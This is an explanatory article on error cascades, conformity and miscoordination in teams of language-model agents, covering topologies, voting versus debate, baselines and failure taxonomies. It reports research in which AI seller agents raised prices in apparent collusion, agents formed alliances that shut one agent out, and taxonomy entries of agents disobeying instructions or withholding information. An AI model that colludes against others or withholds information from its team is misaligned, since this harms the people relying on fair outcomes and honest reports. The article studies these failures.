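# Error cascades, conformity and miscoordination in multi-agent language-model systems

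## How language-model agents are combined into teams

Error cascades, conformity and miscoordination are ways that groups of AI agents fail at a shared task. In an error cascade, one agent's mistake spreads to others that accept it as input. An agent conforms when it drops the answer it would give alone for the one its peers endorse. Agents miscoordinate when they fail to combine the knowledge or work they have between them. These agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2023, developers have combined such agents into teams whose members divide work, debate answers and check one another.

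### Agents, traces and teams

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with software that supplies instructions, keeps a memory of the run and, usually, connects the model to tools such as web search or a program that executes code. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, defines agents as language models that use tools on their own in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish agents from workflows, which send text through several model calls in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. In many experiments, the word "agent" also covers models that answer questions without any tools.

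Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop down formally. The agent starts with a history that contains only the task. At each step,

- action = π(history), where π is the decision rule that the language model carries out;
- observation = E(action), where E is the environment, for instance a search engine that returns results;
- new history = old history + (action, observation).

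Every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can take in at once. The software shortens the history when it exceeds this limit.

A trace is the full record of these actions and observations in one run, including the messages between agents if the run involves a team. Researchers need traces because a final answer shows only that a run went wrong, while the trace can show at which step. When users complained that agents in Anthropic's product missed obvious information, the company's engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor choice of sources or a broken tool until they added full tracing.

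A multi-agent system, or team, consists of two or more agents that pass outputs to one another, or pool them, to do one task. Suppose a user wants a program that turns a folder of receipts into a table of monthly spending. A planner breaks the job into steps: read each receipt, find the date and the amount, and add up the amounts by month. A coder writes the program from the plan. A tester runs the program on sample receipts and sends any errors back to the coder. All three can be copies of the same model with different instructions. An agent that planned, coded and tested within a single history would still be a single agent, even if it reviewed its own draft several times. Kim and colleagues classify it this way because one model instance makes all the decisions in one loop.

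### Four topologies

The topology of a team is the pattern of who receives whose messages. Kim and colleagues distinguish four.

In an *independent* team, the agents work without seeing one another's work, and only a final step, the aggregator, receives their outputs. The aggregator can choose the most common answer, which makes the procedure an isolated vote. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, it joins the outputs together without comparing them, so their figures for independent teams do not describe voting.

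A *centralised* team has an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, hands the pieces to workers and assembles what they return. The workers do not communicate with each other. The designer must decide whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work is finished. Workers generally do not see the whole task, as Reid and colleagues point out, so they depend on how well the orchestrator has divided it. Anthropic's Research feature, which answers complex questions by searching the web and a user's documents, is centralised in this way. A lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window. It then starts subagents, typically three to five, which search at the same time and return their findings. The lead agent decides whether it needs more information. Once it has enough, a separate citation agent matches the claims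 in the report to sources.

In a *decentralised* team, no agent is in charge and each receives the messages of all the others. Reid and colleagues give the example of agents with different specialisms that jointly diagnose an infrastructure fault. The number of one-way channels grows quickly with team size, from six for three agents to ninety for ten.

The *hybrid* topology keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct links between workers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers both this and the centralised form. In *Claude Code Swarms*, the software developer Addy Osmani explains that subagents report only to the agent that started them, whereas members of an "agent team" also write to each other and share a task list. According to Anthropic's documentation, one session leads the team, assigns tasks and synthesises the results, and each teammate has its own context window. Agent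 teams are off by default.

Topology is only one design choice. Two teams with the same pattern of messages can differ in whether the agents share a goal, have different tools, and remember earlier tasks. For example, one team might consist of a personnel agent and a finance agent that each run their own department and exchange messages only when somebody joins the company, while another consists of two agents that debate the answer to one arithmetic problem.

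### One question, by vote and by debate

Much of the research uses short questions with a known answer, because a researcher can then see exactly which agent changed what. For example, a question might ask for the final price of a $50 coat after a shop cuts the price by 20% and then cuts the reduced price by 10%. The price falls to $40 and then to $36. A tempting mistake is to add the two discounts and take 30% off, which gives $35.

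In a majority vote, agents answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, and a program returns the most common one. If agents A and C answer $36 and agent B answers $35, the program returns $36. The three agents can be copies of one model and still disagree, because models choose their words partly at random. The survey *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority voting as one of the most straightforward ways to combine outputs. It also covers refinements, such as a scheme by Chen and colleagues in which each agent states its confidence and more confident answers count for more.

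The debate procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023). Suppose this time that only A answers $36, while B and C answer $35. A majority vote would return the wrong price. In a debate, the program copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the next prompt of the other two, and asks every agent to take the new material into account and answer again. B and C each receive A's reasoning, which applies the second discount to $40, and may switch to $36. But A also receives two answers that contradict its own, and may switch to $35. The program repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds or until the agents agree. If they never agree, it takes a majority vote on their last answers.

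Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, included majority voting among their comparisons, and acknowledged that debate takes more computation than a single answer. With three agents, an opening answer and one revision take six model calls, twice as many as a vote, and the later prompts are longer because they contain the other agents' text. Researchers dispute whether the extra computation improves accuracy, and *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the gain to the vote. The agents write their opening answers before reading one another's, so researchers can count those answers as an independent vote and use a single run to compare results before and after debate.

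### Why developers build teams, and where they use them

The most obvious reason to combine agents into a team is speed. When Anthropic engineers asked for all board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent had to search company by company, while a team could search for many at once. Anthropic reports that running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

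A less obvious advantage of teams is that each subagent has its own context window. It fills that window with search results and passes only a summary to the lead agent, so the team can work through more text than fits in any one window. The drawback is that the lead agent depends on these summaries.

Developers also hope that agents will check one another. A tester that did not write the program has no earlier reasoning in its history to bias its judgment, and a vote can outweigh one agent's error. Teams of agents also result from company structure, which has little to do with accuracy. Reid and colleagues observe that departments automate their work separately, then find that the agent handling new staff has to deal with the agents for computer access and payroll.

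In 2025, Anthropic advised against using teams of agents for work in which all agents need the same context or the parts depend heavily on one another, and said most programming was less suited to teams. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released, on the same day, tools that let a user supervise a group of agents instead of chatting with one. *Dost bylo chatování, Anthropic a OpenAI chtějí, abyste jejich boty řídili*, in the Czech trade publication Computertrends, covered both releases. Anthropic released agent teams in Claude Code and recommended them for tasks that split into independent parts and involve much reading, such as reviewing a large codebase. OpenAI released Frontier, a platform that gives each agent its own identity, memory and access to company systems.

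Most figures on use come from firms with a commercial interest in the technology. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* reports that the data company Databricks recorded 327% growth in multi-agent workflows on its platform in a study covering most of 2025, but this percentage doesn't show how many there were at the start. The study also found that the most popular type of agent on the platform was a supervisor that directs other agents, which suggests that the centralised topology is common in business. In a typical case from finance, one agent identifies the subject of a customer's message, another retrieves the relevant documents and a third checks compliance with the rules.

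Deloitte surveyed more than 500 American business and IT leaders about AI agents between April and June 2026. Its report, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), found that only 15% of organisations had scaled up orchestrated multi-agent systems that work across departments. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reported that another 42% were testing small numbers of agents and 43% were expanding their use. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for companies without agents, so the 15% is probably a share of companies adopting agents, not of all American businesses.

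### Comparing a team with a single agent

A team of agents may outscore a single agent only because it does more computing, so a higher score does not by itself show that teamwork helps. Companies and researchers measure this computing in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team uses about fifteen times as many as a chat, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic also reports that a team outscored a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation, but the reader cannot tell how much of that margin a single agent would have made up with a larger token allowance.

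A fair test of a team needs a single-agent baseline: one agent that does the same task with the same tools and the same total computing budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) fixes the budget of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model generates while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. The single agent receives the whole budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, each worker passes its results to the next, and an aggregator writes the answer. The workers share the budget equally, so four workers with 2,000 tokens get 500 each. Kim and colleagues give teams and single agents the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of steps, so a single agent may take more steps than any one member of a team.

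Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to take the single agent seriously. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Messages cannot contain more about the answer than the material they came from. The proof is easy to follow in words: an ideal reasoner with C in hand could always write the messages M for itself and then apply whatever rule the team applies, so it need never do worse. The weak point is the ideal reasoner. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up there. Nor does the inequality settle anything when the material is too large for one window, or when each agent has access to information that the others lack.

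Giving a single agent and a team the same budget does not ensure that they use the same amount of computing. A limit on thinking tokens does not count the text that agents read, which in a debate includes every peer's answer. Tran and Kiela found that Google's Gemini 2.5 models, working alone, produced far less visible reasoning than their budget allowed, while a team's several calls produced more under the same nominal limit. Use can also differ under a cap on steps, since one side may reach the cap and the other may stop early. Kim and colleagues matched the caps and still measured a coordination overhead, relative to the single agent, of between 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid ones. Fair comparisons therefore need to account for the computing used as well as the computing allowed.

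Comparing a team with a single agent, even a perfectly matched one, shows only whether to use a team. To test whether the agents' messages help, a researcher has to compare the team with the same agents working separately and voting at the end.

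## When a failure counts as arising from interaction

Agents bring their individual weaknesses into a team, so a team can fail for reasons unrelated to the messages its agents exchange. Reid and colleagues distinguish two effects of interaction. It can change how often a familiar failure occurs, as when several agents build on a misreading that any one of them could have made alone. It can also introduce failures that a lone agent does not have, such as breakdowns in coordination. A year later, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) added that some failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal them.

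An interaction-emergent failure is one that appears, or becomes more frequent, because agents receive one another's outputs. The difficulty lies in the word "because". There are four obvious ways to test for it:

- Is the failure impossible with one agent?
- Does it vanish when the agents work in isolation?
- Does the team fail more often than the single-agent baseline?
- Is the failure impossible to trace to one agent's error that would have sunk the task anyway?

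These tests can disagree about the same failure.

### Failures that a single agent cannot have

Some failures need at least two parties. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents sell identical goods, which cost each of them 10 to supply, over ten rounds. The cheapest seller made the sale, so competition should have pushed prices towards 10. Although the instructions never mentioned coordination, prices rose, or stayed at 15 or more, in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient, reward-seeking persona as well. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but collusion counts as arising from interaction however rarely it occurs, because a lone seller has nobody to collude with.

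Most team failures do not pass this test. Reid and colleagues list cascading reliability failures as a hazard for single agents too, and they acknowledge in their follow-up that many multi-agent failures propagate or amplify single-agent ones. If a single agent made an error in 5% of runs and a team made it in 20%, the increase would not count as arising from interaction under this test.

The verdict also depends on how the failure is described. A single agent can give a wrong answer, but a unanimous wrong answer takes several agents. Yet five copies of a model with the same blind spot can be unanimously wrong without communicating. Being impossible with one agent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a failure to arise from interaction.

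### How the baseline decides the verdict

Comparing failure rates avoids the problem of description, but the result depends on the baseline. Take an invented question with two possible answers, one of them right. One agent fails 40% of the time, and a larger computing budget does not help it. Five copies of this agent now answer in isolation, with independent errors, and a program returns the majority answer. The vote fails when three or more copies are wrong:

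- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 23.0%
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 = 7.7%
- all five wrong: 0.4⁵ = 1.0%

The total is 31.7%. Suppose the same five copies discuss the question before they vote, and then fail 38% of the time. The team beats the single agent by two points, yet discussion has cost it 6.3 points. The two comparisons fit together:

38 − 40 = (31.7 − 40) + (38 − 31.7), or −2 = −8.3 + 6.3.

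Voting lowered the failure rate by 8.3 points, but discussion raised it again by 6.3. A researcher who compared the team only with a single agent would see a 2-point improvement, conclude that the team works, and miss the harm from discussion.

That baseline can also mislead in the opposite direction. If each copy were wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among isolated copies would fail 68.3% of the time, because voting raises the error rate when each voter is usually wrong. The team would do worse than its members even though no member had seen another's answer.

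Psychologists face the same choice of baseline when they study memory. People who recall material together typically remember more than any one of them would alone. But Guynn (2024), in *Empirical factors affecting memory in collaborative versus nominal groups*, explains that they often remember less than an equal number of people who work separately and then combine their answers without duplicates. *Meta-Analysis of Collaborative Inhibition Moderation by Gender, Membership, Culture, and Memory Monitoring* treats this combined list as the group's potential. One proposed explanation for the shortfall is that hearing others recall items in a different order disrupts each person's own retrieval strategy. One person's memory is enough to put an item on the combined list, whereas an answer needs a majority to win a vote, so a baseline built from isolated work has to pool that work in a way that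 suits the task.

Researchers also have to run the isolated vote, because they cannot safely calculate its failure rate from the single agent's error rate. The figure of 31.7% assumes independent errors. If the five copies always made the same mistakes, their vote would fail 40% of the time, as often as a single agent, and a failure rate of 38% after discussion would be an improvement of two points. Whether the same team result counts as harm or benefit therefore depends on how much the copies' errors overlap.

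Even a measured difference in errors shows only the net effect of discussion. Over 1,000 questions, the vote in the example gets about 317 wrong and the discussion 380. Discussion may have turned 63 correct majorities into wrong answers and corrected no wrong ones, or it may have turned 163 wrong and corrected 100. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs the answers to each question from before and after the discussion.

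### Removing the messages

The comparison with an isolated vote is one form of the message-removal test, in which the same agents attempt the same tasks without receiving one another's outputs. The test checks whether the failure becomes less frequent, not whether it disappears. In the example, most of the failures would remain, but the failure rate would fall by 6.3 points, which is the net increase due to discussion.

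The researcher has to cut every link between the agents, including those that do not look like messages. Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 report, count any channel through which one agent can affect another, such as a folder that both read and write. Shared feedback can also connect agents. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a game by Riedl in which ten agents each propose a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents never see one another's guesses, only whether the total was too high or too low. Because that feedback depends on everyone's guesses, each agent affects what the others do next.

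Removing the messages from a debate also takes away each agent's second attempt and shortens its prompt, and either change might alter its answer. A better control lets the isolated agents answer again, with irrelevant text in place of their peers' answers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) includes this kind of placebo among four ways to alter the history an agent sees. The other three are repairing an error, inserting one, and attributing the same text to a different source.

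Pakhomov and Nijkamp also show why one rerun proves little. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed script and no language model. Runs restored from the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed all the differences. Language models add their own randomness, so a run that succeeds after a researcher removes a message may have succeeded by chance. The test needs many runs with and without the message.

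Altering a link between agents is sometimes more informative than cutting it. Huang and colleagues aim to change only features of the interaction, such as who communicates with whom, while keeping roles, prompts and objectives the same. In one experiment, agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on a shared processor that was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that finished a stage of its work could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this was free, A and C tended to promote each other and finish their work, while B could not afford to finish. When it cost $80, the alliance was temporary and fewer runs ended with one agent shut out. The fee was the only planned difference, though with six repeated trials, chance may have contributed to the result. The price experiment does not isolate the interaction this way, because its three versions differ in the agents' instructions. It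 shows that instructions may matter, but not how much the sellers' messages contributed.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical alternative that works on recorded runs. It tests whether the state of the whole group predicts what comes next better than any individual part, and compares the result with shuffled data in which the connections between agents are broken. This method can detect coordination, but coordinated agents may do the task well or badly, so it has to be combined with a measure of failure.

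The message-removal test does not suit every team. In a programming team, a coder that never receives the planner's plan will usually do worse, so even a badly coordinated team would look good by comparison. When agents hold different parts of the material, a single agent with all the parts is a more useful baseline. If this agent succeeds and the team fails, the team probably failed to combine what it had. The cause may be a message that nobody sent, in which case the loss comes from dividing the work rather than from anything an agent received.

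### Tracing the failure to one agent

The remaining test traces a failure to a single error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest. They had three experts look for such errors in failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and the experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their annotations. The definition also assumes that the later steps go right once the error is corrected, so an early correction can get credit for avoiding mistakes that other agents might have made anyway.

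Errors that cause a failure only in combination are harder still. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested a method for dividing the blame on an artificial case in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when repeated. In the observed run, both went wrong:

- Repeat one step and keep the other error: the chance of failure falls from 100% to 30%, an effect of 70 points.
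- Repeat one step when the other is being repeated too: it falls from 30% to 9%, an effect of 21 points.
- Repeat both steps: it falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 points.

When each step is tested with the other's error present, the two steps appear to account for 70 points each, or 140 in total, which is more than the 91 available. Shah instead averages each step's effect with and without the other's error, a method called the Shapley value. This gives (70 + 21) / 2 = 45.5 points for each step, and his program estimated 44 and 45. The method divides blame sensibly when the answer is known, but Shah checked it only on artificial cases.

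Other researchers settle such cases by rule. When no single correction would rescue the run, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the error whose correction would reduce the failure most. When several corrections would each work, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) favours the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any intervention that works, but acknowledges that this may not be the earliest cause. These rules help a developer decide what to fix, but applying two of them to the same run could lead to different causes.

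An early mistake does not show that the task would have failed regardless of what followed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 successful debates, using an annotation program that was not shown the outcomes, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates, while failures to recover from an error occurred in 37% of successful debates and 94% of failed ones. The difference in recovery failures is less surprising than it looks, because a debate that never recovers from a serious error will usually fail. But the equal rates of reasoning errors are a good reason to keep examining a trace after finding the first mistake.

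The same study gives a reason not to blame interaction too quickly. Consensus errors became more common in the second round, once agents had seen one another's answers. But on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, and premature consensus also became less common. Some of these teams may have agreed too early because they lacked evidence. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, labeling a failure from its finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused it from what merely accompanied it.

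A failure that cannot be traced to a single agent's error does not prove interaction either. If five agents vote without seeing each other's answers and four are wrong, correcting any one of the four still leaves a wrong majority. No single error decided the outcome, even though the agents never interacted.

### Four hard cases

In many conformity experiments, a single model reads invented answers attributed to peers. If the model drops its right answer, and would have kept it after reading irrelevant text, the invented answers caused the change. But no other agent produced those answers or can react to what the model does next, so the experiment measures only how one agent responds to messages. How often a real team fails in this way also depends on how often its members produce such messages. Measuring that requires an experiment with real peers.

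**An agent is misled by its own earlier mistake.** This failure is not interaction-emergent, because there are no peers to remove, even though the error spreads from step to step. A researcher can still measure the damage by correcting the earlier work before the agent continues. In ChainSWE, a test in which a program contains several bugs to fix, agents solved 58.9% of bugs when each began from a correctly repaired program and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier work, according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues that moved wrong claims, word for word, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. After the move, the models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An error may therefore spread less easily between agents than within one agent,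 at least when the receiving agent can see that the claim is not its own. To attribute a cascade to interaction, a researcher should show that the team recovers less often than a single agent that starts with the same error.

**Copies of one model can share an error without interacting.** Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all derived from one model, that miss the same fraudulent transactions because the model misreads a certain phrase. The agents' agreement makes the result look reliable. But this is a shared error that comes from how the system was built, and it would remain if the agents never exchanged a message. Discussion counts as a further cause only if it makes the failure more frequent, for instance by persuading a sixth, different agent to accept transactions it would otherwise have flagged.

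**A group chooses an answer that no member favoured at first.** This looks like the clearest case of interaction, because a vote among isolated agents cannot return an answer that nobody gave. Reid and colleagues describe a milder version, in which agents repeat a claim until the group treats it as settled, although none of them was very confident in it at first. The researcher must first establish which answer each member favoured. An agent that chooses one option 70% of the time will choose another in the remaining 30%, and may do so during a discussion without any influence from its peers. If agents rarely choose the group's answer when asked repeatedly in isolation, but often choose it in repeated discussions, the change comes from interaction. It counts as a failure only if the group's answer is worse.

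### A procedure for deciding

The tests are most useful in this order:

1. Define the failure by its outcome, such as a wrong final answer, in a way that applies to one agent as well as to a team.
2. Run the single-agent baseline to see whether the team is worth using.
3. If each agent can attempt the whole task, run the same agents with every link cut, the same number of attempts and a suitable pooling rule. A higher failure rate in the connected team is interaction-emergent. Failures that are just as common in isolation come from the individual agents, or from errors they share.
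4. If the agents hold different parts of the material, give all of it to one agent. If that agent does better than the team, treat the difference as a sign of miscoordination, and then alter individual links to see which of them matter.
5. To find the mechanism, correct, insert or relabel particular messages and repeat the runs. Tracing a failure to one agent belongs at this step, as a guide to what to repair.

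The procedure can show whether interaction raises the failure rate, but often not whether it caused a particular run to fail. Given only the two failure rates in the worked example, anywhere from 63 to all 380 of the runs that failed after discussion might have succeeded without it. The agents' opening answers narrow this range, but an agent might have changed its answer on a second attempt even without discussion.

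A higher failure rate in the connected team also does not identify the mechanism. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that a taxonomy can name herding or collusion without determining which rules of interaction are enough to produce it. Comparing two failure rates does not determine those rules either. The procedure is also unsuitable for tasks such as bargaining, which agents cannot do in isolation. Researchers can still vary what each bargainer knows or is allowed to offer, but they have to choose a standard of success from outside the experiment, such as the price that full competition would produce.

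## Taxonomies of multi-agent failure

A controlled comparison can show whether interaction makes a particular failure more common, but the researcher first has to know which failures to look for. Taxonomies supply candidates. Most researchers build them by reading traces of teams that went wrong and sorting the problems into types. The most prominent is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*

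### Building a taxonomy from traces

Expert annotators read 150 traces and grouped the failures they found into 14 modes under three categories. To check that the definitions were clear, several annotators labelled the same traces independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

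Kappa's discount for chance agreement is important because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Two annotators who each marked a mode at random in 10% of traces would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). With that much chance agreement, a kappa of 0.88 corresponds to agreement on about 98% of traces.

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues gave the definitions to a language model. Its labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77. They then used it to annotate 1,642 traces from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). The tasks included programming, mathematics and general work with tools.

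| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures | Needs a second agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Repeats steps already done | 15.7% | No |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | No |
| | Disobeys the task instructions | 11.8% | No |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | No |
| | Acts outside its role | 1.5% | No |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Acts against its own stated reasoning | 13.2% | No |
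| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% | No |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | No |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | No |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Yes |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% | Yes |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Verifies incorrectly | 9.1% | No |
| | Verifies incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | No |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% | No |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures found, not of traces. They depend on the mix of systems and tasks, and they differ in a subset of 210 traces. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists nearly identical percentages as prevalence rates for its own agents. Percentages this close are unlikely to come from an independent measurement, so they should not count as a replication.

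### Which failures need a second agent

The last column of the table, which is not part of MAST, shows whether an agent working alone could fail in each way, judging by the definitions. Only two modes need a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the failures. Most of the failures classed as "inter-agent misalignment", which are about a third of the total, could therefore happen to a single agent. In two fifths of them, an agent reasons its way to one action and then takes another. In others, it drifts off its task or fails to ask the user what an ambiguous request means.

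Interaction could still cause more than 3% of failures. An agent might repeat a step because another agent's message made the step look unfinished, and as the previous section argued, a failure that also occurs in single agents counts as arising from interaction if it becomes more frequent in a team. We can't tell from MAST how often that happens, because Cemri and colleagues counted failures in teams without running single agents on the same tasks.

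Some failures are hard to classify as either single-agent or multi-agent. *MASLab* (2025), a common codebase for many team designs, includes an analysis of AgentVerse, a framework that begins by asking a model to list a set number of agents to recruit. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, badly formatted output caused 57% of AgentVerse's failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53% on a set of exam questions. A model can misformat the list without being influenced by another agent, but it would not have to write the list if it were working alone, so the team's design creates the opportunity for the error.

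MAST also has gaps where a group's decision goes wrong without any one agent making a clear mistake. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three failures of teams that estimate probabilities. Two fit its failure modes. In one, a correct minority view collapsed under criticism from peers, and in the other, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident estimate without checking the evidence passed to them. The third failure, in which agents seeking consensus anchored on the midpoint of their estimates, did not cleanly match any single mode.

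Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute start from the ways in which agents affect one another, and arrive at a list of six failure modes that is closer to the subject of error cascades and conformity:

- **Cascading reliability failures:** one agent's unreliable output spreads and other agents reinforce it.
- **Inter-agent communication failures:** agents misread messages, lose information or get stuck in conversational loops.
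- **Monoculture collapse:** agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- **Conformity bias:** agents reinforce each other's errors when they should be judging independently.
- **Deficient theory of mind:** an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or is trying to do.
- **Mixed motive dynamics:** each agent pursues its own objective sensibly, and the combined result is poor.

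The list is meant to help organisations identify risks, and it has no frequencies attached.

### Better teams or better models

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, without changing the underlying model. ChatDev originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It completed 11 (34.4%) with clearer instructions and 13 (40.6%) with a new topology, so most tasks still failed after either change. With so few tasks, a gain of three could easily be luck, and even a gain of five is weak evidence.

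*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) conjectures that better models will not be enough to eliminate every failure in its taxonomy, because even an organisation of highly capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) cites this conjecture as a finding. But the ChatDev experiment held the model fixed and varied the design, so it shows at most that design matters for a given model. Testing the conjecture would require keeping the design fixed and substituting better models.

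Such a test is more pressing because the traces came from GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama models, all several generations old by late 2026. Repeating steps, losing track of the conversation and acting against one's own reasoning look like weaknesses of individual models, and may well have become rarer since. The conjecture is more plausible for withheld information, since an agent has to know what its colleagues lack before it can supply it. MAST's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often current teams fail in each way, but its definitions remain useful.

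### Failed and successful debates

Successful runs in the MAST data contain failure modes too, so finding one in a failed run does not explain why the run failed. Pitre and colleagues address this problem by comparing failed debates with successful ones. They ran 7,300 debates among three, five or seven agents, usually with at most five rounds, on eight sets of questions and programming tasks. The agents used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Of the 3,543 debates that ended in a wrong answer, the researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 that lasted more than one round.

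The researchers chose six parent categories in advance. A language model then summarised each debate and proposed labels, and the researchers derived 26 subtypes from those labels. One debate can have several labels. The 500 successful debates in the comparison came from the six non-programming sets, and the researchers weighted the failed debates from those sets so that each set had the same share in both groups.

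| Type of error | All 3,211 failed debates | Comparison: successful | Comparison: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 94.9% | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus and decision | 83.4% | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 53.0% | 14% | 53% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 44.5% | 39% | 38% |
| Reasoning and understanding of the task | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 14.2% | 35% | 18% |
| *Subtype:* persistent wrong framing | 62.1% | 8% | 60% |
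| *Subtype:* premature consensus | 59.6% | 20% | 71% |

Reasoning errors do not distinguish failed debates from successful ones (see the previous section), but two of the subtypes do. Premature consensus, in which agents agree before checking the answer, was about 3.5 times as common in failed debates as in successful ones. Persistent wrong framing, in which agents keep a mistaken interpretation after someone offers a correction or an alternative, was 7.5 times as common. Pitre and colleagues conclude that successful teams also make mistakes but recover from them.

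The size of these differences is less certain than the table suggests. As with recovery failures in general, part of the 7.5-fold difference in wrong framing follows from the definition. Successful and failed debates were also annotated differently. For successful debates, the annotating model listed any errors it could support with quotations, without knowing the outcome. For failed debates, it was asked why the debate had failed. Pitre and colleagues suspect that this is why communication errors appear more common in successful debates, and they interpret only the large gaps.

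A second dataset in the same paper offers a fairer comparison. It contains 152 pairs of debates on the same question, one ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. A single model annotated all 304 debates without seeing the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong ones. The 3.5-fold difference almost disappeared once the questions and the annotation were the same. This dataset used a more explicit definition and favoured longer debates, so the result does not refute the earlier figure. But it suggests that hard questions, or the prompt that presupposed failure, may account for much of the difference. There is no similar check for persistent wrong framing.

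### Majorities that were wrong from the start

Answers are easier to compare than labels because a program can check them. Pitre and colleagues recorded whether the majority was right before discussion and whether the final answer was right. Each row below shows how all the debates on one set of questions split into four outcomes.

| Questions | Wrong, became right | Right, became wrong | Wrong, stayed wrong | Right, stayed right |
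|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (financial reports) | 12.8% | 2.0% | 50.3% | 34.8% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 24.9% | 4.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 52.8% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 56.2% | 0.4% | 36.6% | 6.8% |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 16.3% | 1.8% | 62.7% | 19.3% |
| Ethics (moral judgments) | 3.3% | 12.3% | 26.3% | 58.3% |
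| Overall | 20.7% | 3.6% | 40.6% | 35.0% |

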